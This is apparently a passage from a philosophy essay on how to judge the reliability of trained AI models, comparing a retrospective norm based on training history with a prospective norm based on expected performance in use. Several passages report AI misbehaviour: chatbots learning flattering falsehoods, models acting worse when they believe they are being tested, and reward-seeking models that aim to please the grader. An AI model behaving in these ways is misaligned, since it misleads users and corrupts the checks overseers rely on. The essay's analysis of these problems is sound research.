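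If the X-ray program has a function, it might be to score well in training, to serve its designers' purpose or to judge truly whether a patient is ill. Butlin's account favours the first. One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, an image model from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Each step of its training made the correct label for a picture more probable, so agreement with the labels explains its final parameters. When the labels are true, a model that agrees with them also tracks the truth, so we cannot tell from the training history which of the two is its function.

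The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this problem with certain ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Anyone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards, where they die. Whether the tiny magnets give a wrong indication in that case depends on their function. They do if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In the past they indicated the mud by indicating the direction of the field, so their past success is compatible with both descriptions.

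For a trained model, the two descriptions differ wherever labels are wrong. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the scans were right 95% of the time. If their mistakes were random, no program could learn to predict them, and detecting disease would still be the best way to match the labels. But suppose instead that they always missed one early form of disease, which appeared in 5% of the scans. A program that also missed it would match every label, while a program that detected it would match only 95%. Training would favour the program that missed it, and that program's etiological function would be to repeat the radiologists' verdicts, including the false ones.

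The training of language models is tied even less closely to truth, because pre-training rewards them for predicting the next word of a text whether or not the text is true. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward instead of the right answer. Butlin describes a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. The learning rule also raised the estimated value of any action that led to a position from which the program expected a high score, so the program could learn to favor actions that earned nothing at the time. If raters reward a chatbot for whole conversations, it can learn to tell flattering falsehoods in the same way, because they lead to a good rating at the end. A system most plausibly has the function of forming true beliefs reliably when its reward depends on a sound check of the answer, as it can in mathematics.

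One could instead judge a model by its designers' purpose. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, discusses a theory by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp on which a trustworthy AI system is one disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its functions. Besides etiological functions, they recognise design functions, which come from a designer's intentions. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker presumably meant it to cut. By this standard, the X-ray program fails at its job when it misses early disease, regardless of what its training rewarded.

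People can design a thing for a purpose it has never achieved. So even when a design function is the right task, it does not guarantee a record of success, and it cannot support Graham's second step. An etiological function does guarantee such a record, though perhaps at the wrong task.

Performing a function reliably may also not be enough. Nyrup (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, objects to Simion and Kelp that a system's function may conflict with the interests of the person who has to trust it. For example, a shopping assistant whose function is to sell the most expensive products could perform it perfectly and still be a bad adviser.

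### The same parameters without the history

The standard objection to proper functionalism is a thought experiment about a being with no history. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate, called Swampman, seems able to recognise trees and do sums as well as Davidson can. But nothing these faculties did in the past explains why Swampman has them, so they have no etiological function, and proper functionalism seems to deny Swampman any warranted beliefs.

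Graham replies that Swampman is not Davidson's equal at the first moment. Swampman seems to remember a childhood that never happened and holds conclusions he never reasoned to. Even if he believes that there is a red ball ahead, light from the ball has not yet had time to cause the belief. As time passes, Swampman acquires functions, because trial and error preserves the habits that work. Graham also now prefers an organisational theory, on which a part of a living thing gains a function by helping to keep the whole alive, and so helping to preserve itself. The objection succeeds only if there is a period in which Swampman has warranted beliefs but no functions, and Graham doubts that anyone has firm intuitions about such a period.

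Suppose someone fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the trained X-ray program's parameters exactly. With a million 16-bit parameters, the chance of this is about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 million. Graham's replies work less well here. The random program's parameters stay fixed, so it never learns by trial and error, and reading scans does nothing to keep it in existence. It could read scans for twenty years without acquiring a function in either of these ways. Nothing is missing when it reads a new scan, because the image causes the verdict through the same calculation as in the trained program. The point about false memories has more force for stored facts. If a random chatbot answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, it has never processed a text about Australia, and its answer is true only by luck.

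People could give the random program a function by testing it. If a hospital tries a thousand files and keeps this one because its verdicts prove true, those verdicts help to explain why the program is there, and on Garson's theory that may be enough to give it a function. But a defender of the constitutive version who accepts this must concede that the history that matters could consist entirely of the hospital's tests and include no training.

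Demski's essay on what gives thoughts their meaning, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, draws a distinction that is also useful here. Something is historically optimised if an optimiser, such as natural selection or a training algorithm, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves some purpose, whatever its origin. The random program is structurally optimised for reading X-rays, but it was not historically optimised for anything.

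Demski sees a problem with either standard. A historical standard excludes Swampman, at least at first, while a structural one may let in too much. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas probably forms the shape "1+1=2" for an instant, and the hypothesis that the gas is there to express a truth fits that patch perfectly. Demski leaves the choice open. When judging reliability, however, we can exclude the gas without looking at its history, because nobody can test it on 2+2 and it therefore has no success rate, whereas the random program responds to every scan. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's essay, similarly argues in a reply that Swampman has working parts that produce and use representations, and that the gas has none.

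The measure R(d, P) does not depend on a program's history. The trained program and the random one have the same d, so they are equally reliable over every mix of cases. A hospital that knew the files were identical would have no reason to prefer one, just as a hospital that downloads a program from a dubious website can stop worrying about the source once it confirms that the file matches the developer's. If the hospital did not know the files were identical, their history would matter enormously, because almost all random files are useless. The evidential version gives history exactly this role.

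Another argument for letting history count in its own right comes from Schwarz (2025), *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. Schwarz imagines that you build an exact copy of your brain in a vat and activate it on Friday. You and the copy then have the same experiences and apparent memories, so your present evidence arguably leaves open which of the two you are. Schwarz argues that you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person, because you were rightly confident on Monday and have learned nothing unexpected since. If you became unsure, you could be certain to lose money. For example, you would pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket worth a dollar if you once went to school, then sell it back for 60 cents on Saturday.

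If Schwarz is right, the past can directly affect what it is rational to believe now, and the view that only the present can justify beliefs is false. But this gives little support to the constitutive version, because Schwarz's rule is about how one believer's opinions should develop and doesn't require anyone's faculties to have a history of success. The case for the rule also rests partly on future accuracy, since a person who gave up the belief could foresee becoming less accurate.

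### The record as evidence

If a model's history counts as evidence, it must be weighed with other evidence. Computational reliabilism is an attempt to list what that evidence should include. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, it keeps Goldman's basic idea but also requires people to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable.

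These reasons do not have to come from an understanding of the program's inner workings. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, calls them reliability indicators and sorts them into three families:

- **Technical robustness** covers the quality of the data and the code, checks of the output against observations, and how well the same methods did in earlier projects.
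- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers the skills of the experts who built the program, and whether the program or its output fits established science.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers whether the output has stood up to debate among scientists.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and data. In early 2020, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. One of the system's search methods had already worked well in similar projects, and researchers could link the drug to known ways the virus enters cells. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. Richardson agreed that patients with weakened immune systems should not take it, and the critics later accepted that drugs of this type might help some hospital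 patients.

On this approach, a good statistical record is one indicator among several, and it can mislead on its own. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a patient's risk from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which matched the data. But the data reflected the care those patients had received, while physicians reading the score would assume that it compared patients who received the same care. The model's record was accurate for hospitals that did not yet act on its predictions, but a hospital that used the scores to send people with asthma home would remove the care that had kept them safe.

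Durán accepts that the indicators come in degrees and go out of date, but does not say how much weight each should have or what to do when they conflict. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same model.

Another difficulty is that some errors are much worse than others. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. A release decision can account for such errors by weighing harms against benefits, as before. If an error does 2,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the developer should not release the model even if it is right 99.9% of the time.

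### When the setting of use is not in order

Indicators of this kind work best when trained people use a model for the purpose its developers tested it for, nobody tries to fool it, and somebody checks the results. One can object that computational reliabilism assumes these conditions, and so offers little guidance where a model is most likely to go wrong.

Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, although journalists found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. Some of the mismatches may reflect different medical customs rather than mistakes, but a Danish hospital clearly could not assume that the American record would hold there.

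Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. Their example is a rescue robot from the German project KIARA that maps radiation for police officers searching places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The map works for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may have other sources, and gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays. Officers who know this can form true beliefs from the map, but others may walk into danger using it. Schmidt and Blatt also hold that the success rate we demand should rise with the moral stakes, and note that the threat of deliberate attacks may require testing for as long as the system is in use.

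Durán can reply that computational reliabilism was never meant to offer more than this. On this view, a model may be reliable in one place and not in another, every verdict is provisional, and a model that keeps failing will eventually count as unreliable. But someone, such as the forecasting model's owner, would have to suffer those failures first.

Schmidt and Blatt's own remedy is to make the setting more orderly. They want independent certifiers to examine the system together with the people who will use it, and to certify the users' training as well, because few users can judge a program for themselves or even tell which experts to believe. The certifiers need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee, so some knowledge of the inner workings is necessary after all. They also need to be open to public criticism, or there is little reason to trust them. To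 certify the robot, the certifiers would have to find out what the officers understand about the map and what sort of laboratories they are likely to enter, information that the robot's training record does not contain.

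## Judging a model by how it can be expected to perform in use

If the rescue robot's certifiers knew which laboratories the police were likely to enter, they could forecast how often officers would read its map correctly. The prospective norm turns a forecast of this kind into a number. An assessor lists the mixes of cases that a model might meet in use, P₁, P₂ and so on, and gives each one a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The expected reliability of a disposition d is then

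E(d) = w₁ × R(d, P₁) + w₂ × R(d, P₂) + …

Each P includes the right answers as well as the inputs, so the formula also covers cases where people later ask the same questions but the right answers have changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company must choose between two models, A and B, with different dispositions. A is right 99% of the time in training conditions, but would be right only 50% of the time after a certain distribution shift, meaning a change in the mix of cases or in their right answers. B is right 95% of the time in training conditions and would be right 90% of the time after the shift. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the shift will happen.

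E(A) = 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 50% = 84.3%

E(B) = 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% = 93.5%

A is better on the retrospective norm and B is better on the prospective one. The choice depends on the company's credence in the shift:

| Chance of a shift | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 92.5% |

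Choosing B loses 4 percentage points if conditions stay the same and gains 40 if they shift. B is therefore better once the chance of a shift exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The company doesn't need to estimate that chance exactly, only to know whether it is above 9%.

Expected performance differs from actual later performance. B's expected score is 93.5%, but it will actually score either 95% or 90%. There is a 70% chance that the shift will not happen, in which case A would have done better. The company should still choose B, just as people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. If the shift does not happen, the company will have lost 4 points, but its choice was still right given what it knew. On the day of release, nobody could apply a rule that judged models by their actual later performance.

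The company might also keep both models. If it could detect the shift at once and switch from A to B, its expected score would be 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 90%, or 96.3%, which is better than either model alone.

### Dispositions and functions without a history

Alston's view that reliability is a propensity partly supports the prospective norm. His view leaves open which conditions matter, and the prospective norm weights each set of conditions by how likely people are to use the model in them.

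Some philosophers also define functions without reference to the past. On John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's propensity theory, a trait's function is, roughly, an effect that tends to help its bearer survive. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, argues that etiological theories, which define a trait's function by its history, are circular. Explaining what a heart is for by what past hearts did requires a way to tell which past organs were hearts, and Nanay argues that the most plausible way is to pick out the organs whose function is to pump.

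Nanay's own definition considers only the individual organ. Pumping is a heart's function if, in circumstances fairly close to the actual ones, pumping would help the organism survive and reproduce. Wiggling one's ears would help if it killed approaching predators, but those circumstances are too remote to count. By this definition, Swampman's heart has a function from the first moment he exists. The file of random numbers that happens to match the X-ray program might pass a similar test, since its verdicts would help a hospital. This is only an analogy, because Nanay applies the theory of representation to simple states that guide movements such as reaching for a cup, and deliberately leaves out beliefs.

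Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, doubts that function-based theories of mental representation can do without history. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film will not dissolve in water, but we still call it soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions. If a theory relies on an animal's actual conditions, the animal's mental states lose their content whenever conditions are bad, which is implausible. If the theory relies on standard conditions, something has to determine which conditions are standard. The most likely candidates are design and past selection, so the theory would still depend on history.

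The first half of this dilemma is not a problem for the prospective norm, because a hospital wants a reliability figure that falls when conditions get worse. But to calculate that figure we must count the program's true verdicts, which requires knowing what the verdicts mean, and their meaning may come from the program's history.

### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Many philosophers hold that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, which they call the safety condition. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief, but would have formed a false one a minute later. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this condition to trained models, with the example of a program that detects Covid but also mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose the program flags every patient with either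 disease and nobody else. Then 99% of its positive results are correct in a hospital with 99 Covid patients for every SARS patient, but only 67% are correct in a hospital where the ratio is two to one.

Vandenburgh argues that in the second hospital even correct verdicts do not give doctors knowledge, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. Goldman described a similar case in 1976, in which a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of fake ones. On Vandenburgh's account, an error plausibly counts as one that could "easily" have happened if its probability is above some threshold. A model therefore needs to withstand only the shifts people expect in deployment, not every possible shift.

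This is close to the prospective norm, but the two can conflict. A program that recognises gulls by the water behind them may have high expected reliability, because gulls are usually near water. Its verdicts are still unsafe in Vandenburgh's sense, since a warbler could have been in front of the same water. The program is good enough for a rough count of gulls, but not for being sure about a particular bird.

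In *Transglobal Reliabilism* (2006), David Henderson and Terence Horgan rate a process by how reliable it would be across the many possible worlds in which people could have experiences like ours. Careful perception does well by this standard, so even someone deceived by a demon can have justified beliefs. Similarly, one might prefer B to A because B does well in both settings, without estimating the chance of a shift. But a company with excellent evidence against the shift would then give up 4 points for no benefit.

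### Truth as what stays the same

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) similarly suggests judging the truth of a statement by its invariance, meaning whether it holds up when we change the source, the observer or the setting. A sentence's probability doesn't determine whether it is true. If someone filled a language model's training data with the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", the model would come to rate it as probable. The claim would still fail the test of invariance, because encyclopaedias, newspapers and teachers all contradict it.

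The same idea applies to rules for making predictions. In one of Lopez-Paz's examples, a program estimates a quantity from one of its causes and one of its effects. The quantity equals the cause plus random noise, and the effect equals the quantity plus further noise with variance 1. The variance of the first noise differs between settings. Suppose it is 9 in training and 0.01 in use.

- The best rule in training multiplies the cause by 0.1 and the effect by 0.9, and adds the results. Its average squared error is 0.90 in training and 0.81 in use.
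- A rule that takes the cause alone as its estimate has an average squared error of 9 in training and 0.01 in use.

The second rule is the invariant one, because the best estimate from the cause alone is the same in every setting. It does much worse than the first rule in training and much better in use. But choosing a rule only because it is invariant ignores how likely each setting is. If the company were not sure that conditions would change, the invariant rule would have the lower expected error only when the chance of change was above about 91%.

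It is also hard to say which changes should leave a truth unaffected. "It is 2026" is true for a year and then false, so it would fail a test of invariance across years. Lopez-Paz advises against using time periods as the settings when a model learns from new data, because the model would then discard anything genuinely new. Lopez-Paz also accepts that only limited evidence shows training for invariance works better than ordinary training. With enough data, training for invariance might even be unnecessary, since a model would have seen every pattern in every setting, but Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new settings.

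### A model that is always a year behind

Imagine a model that treats the last year in its training data as the current year. Its developers trained it during 2025 on questions that people asked in 2025, so "2025" was always the right answer. When people start using it in January 2026, it will be wrong about the year in every conversation. A rival model that added one to the last year in its data would have been wrong throughout training but right throughout 2026. The first model is better by the retrospective norm, and the rival is better by the prospective norm, at least for use during 2026.

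People always use a model after its training data end, so this gap is easy to predict. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists the release dates of 20 models and the dates their training data ended. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with data that ended in January 2025, a gap of 13 months. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the gap was about two months. After release, the gap grows for as long as people use the model.

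Real models tend to treat the end of their training data as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and checked whether they predicted a verb in the past tense or one in the present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's present. For 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. They also asked models directly what year it was. Two models whose data ended in 2023 answered inconsistently after pre-training, but consistently answered 2023 once developers had trained them on example conversations.

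Telling a model the date only partly corrects the problem, because the model can give the right date and still choose verb tenses that fit an earlier one. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different year in a model's instructions, the model gave that year when asked in 94.6% of trials, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7%.

The same tendency would be very reliable if the question were instead when the model's data end. Tense predicted that date better than an earlier method did. Like the bacteria's magnets, which indicate both north and low-oxygen mud, the model indicated two things that coincided in the past but differ in use.

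Users have also seen models get the date wrong. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3, whose pre-training data went up to 2024, without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model denied that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date once it could look things up. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other people then described similar arguments with models, including over who held political office.

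A search tool does not always prevent the confusion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini's written reasoning treated true news reports as satire or fiction. In one, the instructions gave the correct date, and the reasoning cited it as further evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable. The examples come from one user, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

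### A model that always believes it is in training

Suppose a model always believes "this is training" through a million training episodes and a billion later conversations. It is right in every episode and wrong in every conversation, so its record at release is perfect but its expected reliability in use is zero. Overall, it is right about 0.1% of the time. Training cannot correct the belief with a counterexample, because the belief is true in every training episode.

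The mistake matters because a model's behavior can depend on what it believes about its situation. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* finds that Gemini sometimes interprets a test as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and that this can make undesired actions more common.

Training and use can overlap. Cursor trains its coding model on data from real use, so "this is training" would arguably be true of some conversations with its customers. The example works best for a model whose parameters never change after release.

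A defender of the retrospective norm can say that both examples describe the model's disposition too narrowly. Perhaps its real disposition is to assume that new cases resemble old ones, which is usually a good policy. The disposition can be described either way, which is the generality problem again. But a good average over all sorts of questions doesn't help a user who needs today's date.

### Whose credences count

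Two assessors can apply the prospective norm correctly and still disagree. A developer who thinks the chance of a shift is 5% will prefer A, while a buyer who thinks it is 30% will prefer B. The developer may also have a financial motive for expecting nothing to change.

Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* uses a formula of the same shape to rate credences instead of models. A credence is reliable if it is accurate on average across possible worlds similar to the actual one. A more refined version weights each world by how similar or how normal it is, regardless of what anybody believes. This avoids relying on personal credences, which can be consistent with each other and still badly wrong about the world.

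A buyer cannot look up these weights, however, and has to estimate them. The buyer's credences are best seen as that estimate, and we can measure how accurate such estimates are. One common measure, the Brier score, is 1 minus the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose shifts follow 30% of releases of a certain kind. A forecaster who always gives a 30% chance will average 0.79, while one who always gives 5% will average about 0.73. A buyer who has seen both forecasters' past scores has a reason to trust the first.

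The developer can also publish a separate score for each setting and let buyers estimate for themselves how likely each setting is. A buyer who knows that A scores 99% and 50%, and that B scores 95% and 90%, can then quickly calculate the expected score of each.

### Whether lucky success can justify a disposition

Goldman's benevolent demon, who makes wishes come true, raises a different problem. If future success justifies a disposition, wishful thinking seems justified in the demon's world. In Beddor's version, Ira is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese, and the demon makes this true in Ira's world and in all similar ones. Beddor describes two replies without choosing between them. The first is that Ira's belief is justified, and we resist this only because we usually judge beliefs by how they would do in a world like ours. The second is that the belief is unjustified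 because it would be false in normal conditions, which do not include demons.

Distinguishing expected from actual performance removes much of the difficulty for the prospective norm. Suppose a model always answers "up" when asked whether a share price will rise or fall the next day, and 90% of the prices happen to rise during its first month. If the assessor had no reason to expect this, the model's expected reliability was about 50%, and its good luck does not change that figure.

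Gillespie (2023), in *Agent-centered epistemic rationality*, makes a similar point about people. To judge whether someone inquires rationally, we need to know what policies they follow as well as their past inquiries and successes, because the successes may have been accidental. Gillespie requires people to hold these policies voluntarily and for reasons. A trained model may be unable to do this, but an assessor can at least ask whether its success was accidental.

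If the assessor had good evidence that the demon existed, wishful thinking would do well on the prospective norm. This is the right result for someone deciding whether to rely on Ira's beliefs, since they will turn out true. It does not settle whether Ira, who knows nothing about the demon, is justified in holding them.

### What to do when the future is unknown

Often nobody can give a precise chance of a shift. If the company knows only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, A's expected score is between 84.3% and 96.6%, and B's is between 93.5% and 94.8%. Choosing B would lower the expected score by at most 1.8 points compared with A, while choosing A could lower it by as much as 9.2 points compared with B. This is a good argument for B, but it depends on a further rule about caution, which the prospective norm does not include.

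Conditions that nobody has thought of are a bigger problem. Suppose the company assigns them a probability of 10%. A model's reliability in those conditions could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its expected score could fall anywhere in a 10-point range. Better forecasts of the known conditions would not narrow that range.

Other changes follow a pattern that an assessor can learn. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) tested learning programs on two classification tasks that alternated every 500 steps. In one experiment, the right answers in the second task were the reverse of those in the first. The best fixed rule for one task is right about 92% of the time on that task and 8% on the other, so it averages 50%. One standard program adapted to each task, but its errors jumped at every switch. A program that learned the schedule could keep a rule for each task and switch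 rules when the task changed.

The Future Learning Collective also conjectures that some sequences of tasks are too complicated for anyone to learn to predict from a finite amount of past data. An assessor facing such a sequence could still use the formula, but would have no good basis for the credences.

### Whether the two norms are really the same

All our evidence about the future comes from the past, so the prospective norm may seem to reduce to the retrospective one. Hundertmark's dilemma is similar, because we have to appeal to history to say which conditions are standard.

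Evidence about the world and a model's own record both come from the past, but they can support opposite verdicts on the model. The model that answers "2025" has a perfect training record, even though centuries of calendars show that 2026 comes next. In the alternating tasks, the past data show that the next task will differ from the present one. The 50% figure for A might come from a test on cases unlike those in training. That test is also in the past by the time of release, but it measures A's performance outside the setting it was trained in.

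The objection succeeds in one situation, when the company has no evidence of a coming change and is certain that the data in use will match the training distribution. A then scores 99% and B 95% under both norms. The company may still have reason to look for more evidence. If it found that the chance of a shift was 30%, it would switch to B and raise its expected score by 9.2 points.

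## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

Human minds, like trained AI systems, were shaped in one setting and are now used in another. Natural selection shaped our eyesight, memory and reasoning while people lived by hunting and gathering, and we now use them to drive cars and read contracts. Many philosophers think this history gives us a reason to trust our minds. If they are right, a model's training might likewise give us a reason to trust the model.

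### The selection argument

1. What an animal believes affects what it does.
2. Animals that act on true beliefs tend to survive and reproduce better than animals that act on false ones.
3. Offspring inherit their parents' ways of forming beliefs, so the more accurate ways spread.
4. Human ways of forming beliefs have come through a very long period of such selection.
5. They are therefore mostly reliable, at least about matters that affected our ancestors' survival.

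Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, put the second step into a formula. Let p be the probability that some claim is true, e₁ the chance that the animal gets it wrong when it is true, and e₂ the chance that the animal gets it wrong when it is false. A correct belief brings a benefit of b₁ in the first case and b₂ in the second. Leaving out whatever the animal gets regardless of its belief, its expected payoff is

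p × b₁ × (1 − e₁) + (1 − p) × b₂ × (1 − e₂).

Lowering either error rate raises an animal's average benefit, so the fittest possible animal makes no mistakes. If both benefits are 10, an animal that is wrong 20% of the time averages 8, and a rival that is wrong 10% of the time averages 9.

The brain's oxygen use also supports the argument. A human brain uses up to 20% of the body's oxygen, and selection would have removed such a demanding organ if it had brought no advantage. Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, take this point from the philosophers John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths, who also reject the objection that selection favours fitness instead of truth. In their view, beliefs help an animal to survive by being true, much as a squirrel's tail helps it to survive by improving its balance.

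### Plantinga's objection

In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that selection acts only on behaviour, and that many combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. In his example, a prehistoric man named Paul survives by running away from a tiger. He may run because he believes the tiger is dangerous, or because he thinks it is a friendly pet, wants to stroke it, and believes that running away is the best way to do so.

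Plantinga concluded that if evolution happened and there is no God, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts both claims then has a reason to doubt all their own beliefs, including those two.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that Plantinga had ignored which variants were available for selection to act on. Plantinga's story shows that false beliefs could save Paul from one tiger, but not that they would generally work as well as true ones. Paul must also avoid snakes, fires and cliff edges. He would need a new lucky combination for each, whereas a single ability to recognise danger would cover them all. This is a good reply to the claim that reliable faculties are improbable. But Plantinga is still right that we can't tell from good behaviour which beliefs produced it, and this matters more for trained models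 than for Paul.

### When false beliefs pay

A more modest objection is that some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose that two rustles in every hundred come from a predator, and that an animal loses 1 unit by running away needlessly and 99 by failing to run from a predator. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always runs is wrong 98 times and loses 98 units, while an animal that never runs is wrong only twice but loses 198.

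Psychologists call this idea error management theory. Fox, in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, describes several biases that fit it. People see an approaching spider as moving faster than an approaching ball, and a drop looks greater from the top than from the bottom. But Fox doubts that we inherit biases in our considered beliefs. Some psychologists hold that women inherit a tendency to doubt whether men will commit to a family, because a mother who trusted the wrong man could once have lost her child as a result. Women past menopause don't show this bias, nor do women who are very interested in a committed relationship. Fox infers that people learn how much evidence to demand from how much a mistake would harm them. If so, we have inherited an ability to adjust our standard of evidence, not a standard fixed by the harm that mistakes did in the past.

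The cautious animal may not have a false belief. A person who runs from a rustle may think that there is only a 2% chance of a predator and that 2% is too high a risk. Cautious behaviour is therefore weak evidence of unreliable belief.

Roche and Sober have an example in which the beliefs themselves are false and still pay. Two frogs hunt where both flies and airgun pellets pass by. The safe frog has a single belief for both, "that's a fly or a pellet", and eats whatever prompts it. It is never wrong. The risky frog tries to tell the two apart, eats only what it takes for a fly, and sometimes makes mistakes. Write s₁ and s₂ for the shares of flies and pellets, b for the benefit of eating a fly and c for the cost of eating a pellet. Let e₁ now be the chance that the risky frog takes a fly for a pellet, and e₂ the chance of the opposite mistake. The risky frog does better exactly when

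c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁.

The left side is what the risky frog saves by refusing pellets, and the right side is what it loses by refusing flies. Suppose 40% of passing objects are flies and 50% are pellets, eating a fly gains 10 units and eating a pellet loses 4, and the risky frog makes each mistake 20% of the time. The risky frog then gains 2.8 units per object on average, against 2 for the frog that is never wrong. The risky frog can do better even if it misidentifies nearly every fly and pellet, provided that pellets are common and harmful enough. In Roche and Sober's numbers for that extreme case, though, a frog that ate nothing would do better than both.

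Roche and Sober claim only that such cases are possible, not that any real animal is an example. They find it plausible that the basic pattern is common, since in many places bad food is more plentiful than good food and its harm is greater than good food's benefit. The example also shows that vague claims can give a disposition a perfect success rate. An image model that labels every animal "animal" has a higher R than one that names the species, but it is less useful.

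### Arguing faculty by faculty

Vlerick and Broadbent accept that the selection argument defeats a blanket doubt about human beliefs, but deny that it justifies any particular kind of belief beyond the everyday ones our ancestors' lives depended on. Untrained intuitions about physics, for example, predict well where a thrown stone will land. They also include the false assumption that moving things naturally come to rest, which is harmless on Earth because of friction. Selection favoured intuitions that worked for stones, but this doesn't show that they work for satellites.

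They propose to assess each faculty separately in each domain, using a test from the philosopher Peter Lipton: if the faculty were unreliable there, would we have noticed? We can't tell that a thermometer is faulty from its own past readings, but we can by comparing it with other thermometers. This method still uses human faculties to assess human faculties, but it can show that a faculty is unreliable, and it often has. For example, psychologists have used ordinary reasoning to discover how badly people reason about probability.

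The reply seems right, and it weakens the case for judging a faculty by its origins. Once we have checked a faculty in the domain where we want to use it, we no longer need to know whether selection favoured it, so its history matters most in domains where we can't check it.

### The same argument about a trained model

To apply the selection argument to a trained model, replace survival with a score:

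1. What a model treats as true affects its outputs.
2. True outputs score better than false ones.
3. Training preserves and strengthens whatever raises the score.
4. The model has come through a great deal of training.
5. Its belief-forming dispositions are therefore mostly reliable.

The first premise is safe to accept, since a model's outputs are our main evidence of what it treats as true. The fourth premise is true of every trained model. Whether the second is true depends on the score, and for language models it is often false.

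Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model knows the answers to 600 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is 680, with 320 false answers. If it admits ignorance, it scores 600 and gives no false answers. The less reliable disposition scores higher, much as the risky frog eats better than the frog that is never wrong. If each false answer instead lost a point, the expected score for guessing would fall to 360, while admitting ignorance would still score 600. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the best-known tests to change the scoring in roughly this way. They argue that adding new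 tests for invented facts would not be enough while the old tests still dominate the rankings.

They also trace some errors to pre-training. A model cannot avoid false statements that it can't distinguish from true ones. A person's date of birth follows no pattern, so if the training text mentions it once or never, the model may produce a plausible but wrong date. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models invent more about concepts that were rarer in their training data, and that they treat rare concepts much like nonexistent ones. The selection argument therefore supports a model's beliefs about the capital of Australia much better than its beliefs about an obscure disease.

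The third premise is roughly true, but it covers everything that raises the score, including dispositions that have little to do with truth.

### Models that side with their grader

One such disposition, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader (the process that scores the outputs) will reward and then produce it. When the grader rewards true answers, a reward-seeking model gives true answers, so its training record looks the same as that of a model that tries to answer correctly. This is the same problem Plantinga raised about evolution, with the score in place of survival.

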